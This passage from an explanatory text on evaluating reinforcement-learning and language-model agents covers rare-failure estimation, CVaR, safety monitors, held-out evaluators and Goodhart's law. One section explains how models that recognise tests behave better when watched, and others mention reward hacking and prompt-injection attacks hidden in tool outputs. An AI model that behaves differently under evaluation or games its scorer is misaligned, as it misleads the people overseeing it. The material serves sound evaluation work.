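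Estimating a failure rate from hand-picked tests requires a correction, since the tests contain too many hard cases. Importance sampling gives each failure a weight:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, $p_X(x_i)$ is how often its starting condition occurs in normal use, and $q(x_i)$ is how often that condition occurs in testing.

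Suppose the parcel robot breaks doors only when the lobby is crowded. The lobby is crowded on 1% of runs, and the robot breaks a door on 1% of those. If the designers crowd the lobby for half of 2,000 test runs, they will see about ten failures. Crowded runs are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is (10/50)/2,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. A random sample of 2,000 runs would probably contain no failures.

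The method becomes unreliable if the predictor misses some kinds of failure. If the robot also occasionally breaks a door in an empty lobby, each of those failures counts about 100 times as much as one in a crowd, so the estimate jumps depending on whether the test happens to include one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor would not be enough if the finished agent failed in completely different ways from its earlier versions. Running random tests alongside the predictor limits the total testing needed to at most twice what random testing alone would require. Their search also covers only starting conditions that the agent could meet in training, whereas the adversaries that beat KataGo used a strange style of play. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that methods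 like importance sampling deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous outside a simulator.

Researchers have begun to estimate rare failures of language models in a similar way. Safety training changes a model's output probabilities, and Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use those changes to find a way of making failures more common again. They measure the higher failure rate and calculate the original one from it. With about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan of unlabelled ones, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Direct testing can require hundreds of thousands of outputs. Even much lower rates matter, because a failure with a probability of one in a billion will happen regularly if a billion people run agents all day.

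### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst given share of episodes. If $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest return in a test of $N$ episodes, $R_{(2)}$ the second lowest and so on, the estimate for the worst share $\alpha$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)},\qquad k=\lceil\alpha N\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose for a moment that the parcel robot's deliveries are all identical except for the accident. Among 10,000 episodes, the worst 1% are 100 episodes, and on average one of them contains a broken door. The accident lowers the average of those 100 episodes by 1 point, instead of lowering the overall average by 0.01. Over the worst 0.1%, it lowers the average by 10 points.

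An evaluator can compute CVaR from recorded returns, even though Markov rewards usually can't express caution about risk. But CVaR reflects an accident only if the accident happened in the recorded episodes. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the worst 1% are ten episodes, and nine times out of ten none of them includes a broken door, so the CVaR shows no loss, just like the mean.

Ordinary bad luck also accounts for many of the worst episodes. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the worst 1% average about 27 points below the mean even without accidents, and the broken door lowers that average by less than 1 point. CVaR reveals more when evaluators apply it to a count of the harm alone.

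### Variation between runs of one policy

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. A second robot has the same expected return but cooks a decent breakfast every day, which most people would probably prefer. Flageat and colleagues propose scoring a policy by its lower confidence bound:

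$$\text{LCB}(\pi)=\text{mean return}-\alpha\cdot\text{MAD}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between a run's return and the median return. Users choose $\alpha$ according to how much they value consistency, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary mean.

They ran each trained policy 256 times. On a simulated four-legged robot with noisy movements, a leading algorithm called SAC averaged 6,752 points with a MAD of 119. Evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying many slightly altered copies, averaged 4,349 points with a MAD below 1. On these figures, evolution strategies are the better choice once $\alpha$ exceeds about 20, while SAC is still better for a user who cares less about consistency.

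The LCB can miss even fairly common failures because it uses the MAD, which Flageat and colleagues chose for its resistance to outliers. If a superb breakfast scores 100 and a burnt one 0, the median is 100 and most runs match it exactly, so the MAD is 0. The standard deviation, which they also tried, would be about 36 here. In the broken door example, though, the standard deviation rises only from 10 to 10.05.

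### Harm counted in each episode

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, applied CVaR to harm instead of return. Their agents play a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. The researchers counted the animals killed in each of about 2,400 episodes per method, and compared agents with similar returns. One training objective applies a utility to each episode separately, like the ESR in the lunch example, and allows one killing per episode.

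| Training objective | Mean return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utility applied to each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on average killings | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent looks worst, but it also killed almost twice as often on average as the other two, so the mean would have revealed the problem. Comparing the other two is fairer because their returns and average killing rates are nearly the same. Of these, the agent with a limit on its average exceeded one killing in about three times as many episodes as the other.

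The difference was larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. At matched returns, the agent trained on each episode separately exceeded its allowance by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on its average. This evidence is weaker because one training run collapsed. All the results come from one game with three training runs per method, and the paper is still under review.

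Singh and colleagues accept averages for some objectives. The mean is the right measure of a robot's electricity use, because the robot can make up for using too much on Monday by using less on Tuesday. But if an agent kills an animal in one episode, behaving well in the next doesn't undo the harm, so the mean is not a suitable measure of it.

### Raising the penalty

Perhaps the designers set the penalty too low. If the penalty for a broken door were 1 million points instead of 100, broken doors would lower the expected return by 100 points instead of 0.01, which would be hard to overlook.

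But the designers see only the average from their test. A test of 1,000 episodes still has a 90% chance of containing no accident, in which case the average is about 100 points too high. Raising the penalty makes the error in a typical test 10,000 times larger.

In long tests, a large penalty does help, because it makes the accident stand out from ordinary variation. It reduces the 3.8 million episodes required earlier to about $1.96^2/p\approx38{,}000$. An even larger penalty can't reduce the number much further, because it magnifies the accident's average effect and its random fluctuations equally. The designers would have needed only about 30,000 episodes to have a good chance of seeing a broken door, whatever its penalty.

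An agent also has to fail during training to learn from a penalty for failing. Both agents in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues still failed despite large penalties. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, they found that its reliability had risen and fallen, so taking the final version would not have produced a reliable agent. Random testing couldn't identify the best version either, because 36 of the 50 never failed in the test. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Training the car on tracks with sharper turns, which exposed it to difficult conditions more often, cut its failure rate about twentyfold.

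## Measuring performance separately from reward

Uesato and colleagues had to look beyond the reward to find the most reliable version of their humanoid. The general argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An evaluator wants to know whether a policy meets each of its goals in the conditions where people will use it.
2. A reported return is a weighted sum of objectives, computed from a stand-in for the intended goal, under training conditions, and averaged over episodes.
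3. Because of these steps, a policy that meets every goal can have the same return as one that fails some of them.
4. If two such policies have the same return, the return can't tell the evaluator which of them they have.

The return alone is not enough to evaluate an agent. The evaluator also needs to separately report measures that the agent was not trained to maximise.

Someone who disagrees with the conclusion could, for example, reject premise 1 because they want only a total. If a policy affects only electricity bills and late fees, its owner may not care how the total breaks down. This is reasonable until the policy affects people who never agreed to how the total weighs its effects, such as those walking in the corridor.

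An evaluator who writes a new reward for the real goal and computes it in a new building has made a separate measure, even if they still call it a return. An engineer might reject premise 2 and propose a better return, with a corrected reward and more varied test conditions, but that would also be a separate measure.

The boat that sailed laps and the boat that moved back and forth both earned 50 points, so premise 3 describes something that can happen. The serious objection is that such cases are rare, since policies with higher returns are usually better in other ways too. That may be true of a particular task, but researchers can only find out by measuring something besides the return.

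Premise 4 is a matter of logic. An evaluator may know more than the return, such as that a training method has never produced a dangerous policy, but somebody must have learned that by looking at something other than returns.

### Counting violations

The simplest separate measure is the number of times a policy does something it shouldn't. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, is a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. At every step, the program calculates a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe events. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, also calculates reward and cost separately and adds more robots and tasks.

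Researchers who use Safety Gym usually report the average return and the average cost per episode. They can also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. Suppose two parcel robots finish training with the same policy, but one bumped into 50 people while learning and the other into 5,000 in the same number of steps. Their costs after training are equal, but the second robot's cost rate is 100 times higher. This difference matters a great deal if the robots learn in an occupied building rather than a simulator.

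A violation count covers only events that somebody has defined and a sensor can detect, so it still omits the broken vase. A light brush also counts the same as a hard knock unless the designers record severity. A robot that never leaves the depot has no violations, so the count means little without the number of deliveries.

### Separate returns for safety and the mission

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, calculate one return for safety and another for the mission. They developed this for runtime monitors, which are components that watch a perception model while it works and raise an alert when they distrust its output. Averaged over the conditions of use, their three measures are

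$$\begin{aligned}\text{Safety Gain}&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^{S}_{\text{monitored}}-R^{S}_{\text{unmonitored}}\big]\\ \text{Residual Hazard}&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^{S}_{\text{perfect}}-R^{S}_{\text{monitored}}\big]\\ \text{Availability Cost}&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^{M}_{\text{unmonitored}}-R^{M}_{\text{monitored}}\big]\end{aligned}$$

where $R^S$ is the safety return, $R^M$ is the mission return, and "perfect" refers to a system whose perception model never makes a mistake.

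Take policy B from the delivery example, which needs 10 minutes per delivery and collides on one trip in five. Its mission return is 100 − 10 = 90, and its safety return is −0.2 if each collision counts as −1. Suppose a monitor that makes the robot pause near people cuts collisions to 0.04 per delivery but raises the time to 13 minutes, and that perfect perception would prevent every collision. (These figures are invented.)

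The Safety Gain is then 0.16, the Residual Hazard is 0.04 and the Availability Cost is 3 points. The first two add up to 0.2, the robot's hazard without the monitor. The ordinary return rises from 80 to 85, which shows that the monitor helps but not that 40 people still get hit in every 1,000 deliveries. A monitor that permanently stopped the robot would have a perfect Safety Gain and no Residual Hazard, and only the Availability Cost would show that the robot no longer delivers anything.

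Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute these measures exactly, because that would require predicting everything that follows from each alert. Evaluators instead estimate them on a labelled dataset and have to assume that it represents real use. They also have to decide what counts as a hazard. It is less dangerous for a car to fail to detect a pedestrian on the pavement than one on the road, but researchers who study image classifiers often assume that every undetected mistake is equally dangerous.

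### Scoring a set of policies

Some methods produce a set of policies instead of one. For example, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains policies with different weights so that each stakeholder can pick one. Researchers often compare such sets by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a set covers.

With two objectives, the evaluator chooses a reference point with poor results on both, draws a rectangle from it to each policy's return vector, and measures the total area that the rectangles cover. In general,

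$$HV(S)=\operatorname{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{v\in S}[z,v]\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of return vectors, $z$ is the reference point and $[z,v]$ is the box between $z$ and $v$.

The robot described earlier can deliver (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) lunches to two floors. If the reference point is (0, 0), the one-sided policies cover no area because their rectangles have no height or no width. Adding the balanced policy raises the hypervolume from 0 to 16. The set therefore scores higher for including a compromise that no weighted sum would select.

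The result depends on the reference point. With (−1, −1), the two one-sided policies cover 21 and all three cover 37. Hypervolume also combines the objectives into a single number, so it has some of the same problems as a return. Measured from (0, 0), a set containing only (8, 2) covers 16, and so does a set containing only (4, 4), even though the second floor's score is 2 in one and 4 in the other.

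### Falls in a walking robot

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a four-legged robot that lets the user set the relative importance of following commands, keeping the body steady and saving energy. The reward also includes terms for a workable gait, such as how long each foot stays in the air. The paper tests four ways of handling these gait terms and measures falls under challenging simulated conditions.

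| Gait terms | Training reward | Hypervolume | Falls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed, whatever the user's priorities | 27.06 | 0.693 | 6.0% |
| Removed | 25.63 | 0.906 | 13.1% |
| Included in the three objectives | 26.72 | 0.626 | 16.5% |
| Treated as a fourth objective | 26.86 | 0.512 | 21.8% |

The first and last versions differ by less than 1% in training reward, but the last fell more than three times as often. Among the three versions that Mousa and colleagues rejected, those with a higher training reward fell more. These results are direct evidence against the view that a higher return usually means a better policy in other ways, although four versions of one robot can't show how common the problem is. The falls happened under tougher conditions than training, so the table doesn't separate the effect of changing the measure from the effect of changing the conditions.

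Hypervolume would have been an even worse guide. The version without gait terms had the highest hypervolume, but it fell twice as often as the first version and didn't produce a workable gait when set to save energy. Hypervolume measures only the three objectives, which don't include falls.

In another test, Mousa and colleagues compared their policy with earlier controllers, giving equal weight to the three objectives. RMA earned a slightly higher training reward than TAR (24.8 against 24.2) but fell more often (18.2% against 14.5%). The new policy fell least often, at 7.4%, and tilted least in the worst cases, as measured by CVaR. It also had the worst energy score of the four controllers, so someone whose robot has a small battery might reasonably choose another.

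A hypervolume doesn't show whether the user gets what they ask for. Mousa and colleagues checked this by calculating the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on that objective. A value of 1 means raising the weight always raises the return. Across 100 settings, the correlation averaged 0.84 for the three objectives.

They then tested a real robot, with five trials per condition. At low speed, the setting that prioritised stability had the smallest peak tilt of the four tested, but the robot's speed was off by 2.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 for the balanced setting. Even a well-chosen safety measure can therefore look best when the robot performs its task worst.

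### New conditions and a second evaluator

Testing an agent in situations it didn't see during training can show whether it has memorised a route, but it can't reveal a faulty score if the same scoring is used in the test. The agent that put a bucket over its head would still score well in a new garden, because the tomatoes there would also look well watered to it.

A held-out evaluator scores an agent's behaviour with a measure that played no part in training. This is easiest when the true reward is known. Adikari and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from the preferences of several teachers, then plotted the true returns, which the agents could not access. The learning curves therefore show whether the agents improved on the real objectives and not only on the learned ones. Outside a simulator, however, the held-out evaluator is usually another proxy for the true reward.

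*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a separate performance measure to check a method that improves language-model agents. The agent makes seven attempts at each trip-planning request. An evaluator scores each attempt on how many of the user's requirements it meets, how well the agent uses its tools, and how far untrusted content influences it. A model uses this feedback to rewrite the agent's instructions for the next attempts, and a fixed rule then picks one of the seven.

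The same evaluator guides the search and scores the result, so an attempt could score highest by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues therefore rescored the attempts with a second evaluator whose feedback the search had never used. The two evaluators ranked the attempts similarly (correlation 0.91) and led to the same choice for 85.6% of requests.

| Change from the unimproved agent | Original evaluator, range over three models | Held-out evaluator |
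|---|---:|---:|
| Requirements met (0 to 1) | +0.092 to +0.096 | +0.088 |
| Quality of tool use (0 to 1) | +0.012 to +0.046 | +0.010 |
| Safety risk (0 to 1) | −0.096 to −0.133 | −0.087 |

Every improvement measured by the held-out evaluator is slightly smaller than the smallest improvement measured by the original one, which suggests that most of the gain was real. But the choice changed for about one request in seven, so the held-out score is useful even when two evaluators mostly agree.

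Jiang and colleagues also reported audit metrics, which they calculated but did not optimise. With the Gemma model, the average score for tool-use quality rose by only 0.012. This small rise obscured a large change over the same attempts, as the share of runs without any invalid, repeated or premature action rose by 36 percentage points.

A second evaluator can't catch mistakes it shares with the first. If neither checks whether the hotel has step-free access, both will approve a trip that a wheelchair user can't take. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out every kind of overfitting to the metrics.

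### A scorecard for the delivery robot

The scorecard below adds other measures for policies A and B from the delivery example. The first four rows follow from the example, and the last four are invented.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected return | 80 | 80 |
| Minutes per delivery | 20 | 10 |
| Collisions with people per 1,000 deliveries | 0 | 200 |
| Average collisions in the worst 10% of deliveries | 0 | 1 |
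| *Invented:* collisions per 1,000 deliveries on wet floors | 5 | 320 |
| *Invented:* deliveries completed when the usual corridor is blocked | 55% | 93% |
| *Invented:* glass doors scraped per 1,000 deliveries | 90 | 4 |
| *Invented:* people hit during training | 2,100 | 900 |

The rows for minutes and collisions separately report two quantities that the reward combines in a weighted sum, and the row for the worst deliveries shows poor results that the average can hide. The wet floors and the blocked corridor test performance in conditions outside training. The count of scraped doors measures something that the reward left out.

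Most people would reject policy B because of how many people it hits. But the scorecard also shows two problems with policy A. It scrapes doors because it keeps close to the walls, and it often gives up when it has to find another route. A designer can work on both problems, but could not have identified either from the return of 80 alone.

The scorecard also has gaps. If policy A had zero collisions in a test of 1,000 deliveries, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. The scorecard also has no row for the number of people the robots frightened without touching them.

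### Rankings and release decisions need one answer

Somebody eventually has to combine the measures, because a company must decide whether to release a policy and a competition needs a winner. Reporting the measures separately lets people make that decision after seeing the results, using a rule that others can inspect.

Jiang and colleagues, for example, use a rule that discards any attempt that meets fewer requirements or carries more risk than the first attempt. From the rest, it picks the one with the best tool use, breaking ties by lower risk and then by more requirements met. One request was for a three-day family trip from Columbus to Newark on a budget of \$1,200. The table shows the first attempt and the last three of the seven.

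| Attempt | Requirements met | Quality of tool use | Safety risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.650 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| Fifth | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.230 |
| Sixth | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.300 |
| Seventh | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.200 |

The fifth and sixth attempts tie on tool use, and the fifth wins because its risk is lower. A company that puts safety first would choose the seventh instead, and it could do so without repeating the search because the separate scores are still available.

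The rule is also weak because it compares risk with that of the first attempt. That risk was 0.900 in the table, so almost any plan would have passed. A fixed upper limit on risk would be safer.

When the measures disagree and no ranking rule is widely accepted, evaluators can report that the ranking depends on the rule. METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for one model.

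### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975. If designers use a separate performance measure to improve an agent's policy, that measure may become as unreliable as the reward it was supposed to check.

This can happen even if nobody exploits the measure deliberately. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If designers test seven policies and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.9 above average, but only about 0.96 of that will be true quality and the rest will be luck. A second evaluator with independent errors would on average report the correct 0.96.

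A learning agent can discover behaviour that raises its score but has no quality at all. This makes methods that train agents to pass tests difficult to evaluate.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke) replaces the handwritten reward with two kinds of test. Pass-fail tests define success, for example by requiring a walking robot's torso to stay above a certain height. Indicative tests return a number, such as the average torso height, to guide learning.

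To train the agent, the algorithm compares pairs of recorded episodes and ranks the one that passes more tests higher. It breaks ties in favour of the episode that passes a test earlier episodes rarely passed, and uses the indicative tests if the two are still tied. It then learns a reward function that agrees with these rankings. The agent still maximises accumulated reward, but the reward now comes from the tests.

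This addresses a real problem. In a standard task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast while standing tall and upright. Its usual reward at each step is

$$r=\frac{3\,\text{stand}+\text{upright}}{4}\times\frac{5\,\text{move}+1}{6}$$

where each term is 1 when the robot fully meets that goal. If only the standing term falls to 0.8, the reward is 0.85. If only the movement term falls to 0.8, the reward is 0.83. Missing the height therefore costs slightly less than missing the speed by the same proportion, which is not obvious from the formula. A robot trained on this reward stayed upright but didn't stay tall enough. The robot trained on tests ran equally fast and met the requirements for both height and posture.

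The designers had to choose thresholds instead of weights, and thresholds are easier to understand. But once they train the agent on the tests, a pass is no longer independent evidence of good performance. Like a high return, it shows that training worked.

Yu and colleagues argue that test results evaluate a policy more accurately than accumulated reward, yet their learning curves show the return under the usual reward. For an agent trained on tests, that return is a separate measure because the agent never received the usual reward. Whether a measure is separate depends on how the agent was trained, so the same return would not be an independent check on an agent trained to maximize it.

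The check is weak here because Yu and colleagues built their tests from the same quantities as the usual reward. Neither would detect it if the robot wore out its joints. Their plots revealed one defect that the tests had missed, which was that the robot trained on tests was less steady in its height, posture and speed. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for variation in height. That would probably help, but the variation would then be another target, and evaluators would need something else to check it.

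The practical response to Goodhart's law is to keep some measures out of both training and the choice between versions. Evaluators can use these measures rarely, record each use, and replace them when designers have seen the results too often. The measures still become less informative, though more slowly, because designers who change a policy in response to a result are selecting policies partly by that measure.

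### Models that recognise tests

A measure is also less useful if an agent behaves differently during tests, as agents did in the absent-supervisor gridworld. *Coding or Cheating?* found that some language models can recognise a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in $0.1\times5\%=0.5\%$ of their tasks, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in this figure without correcting it.

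Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests and realistic ones, since a large gap is a warning. After release, they can check a random sample of the model's work for users, where there is no test for it to recognise.

Each of these methods has limits. A realistic test of a dangerous action still needs a fake target, which a capable model may detect. A small gap between the two kinds of test could mean that the model behaves the same everywhere, or that it recognised both. Checks after release find harm only once it has happened. Evaluators who can't rule out that the model recognised a test should treat a good result as describing how it behaves when it may have detected the test.

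### Passing tests does not prove safety

Jiang and colleagues tested their method against attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools. With the Qwen3 model, attacks succeeded in 6 of 64 cases (9.38%) against the original agent and in none against the improved one. By the rule of three, zero successes in 64 cases are still compatible with a true success rate of almost 5%. This estimate assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but attackers have an incentive to use different ones.

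In another setting, no attack succeeded against any version, including the unimproved one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from this result whether their method improves safety. Finding no successful attacks is more informative when the same test has exposed failures in another agent, so evaluators should include a deliberately weak agent for comparison.

The objection is therefore correct, but it applies at least as much to the return. The four premises show that an evaluator needs more than the return, but they don't show that any list of other measures is enough. Passing every test supports only a limited claim about a policy, such as "fewer than 3 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, on dry floors, in this building". An owner can limit the release accordingly by starting with two robots on one floor, adding a monitor that can stop them, and counting collisions before sending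 them anywhere else.
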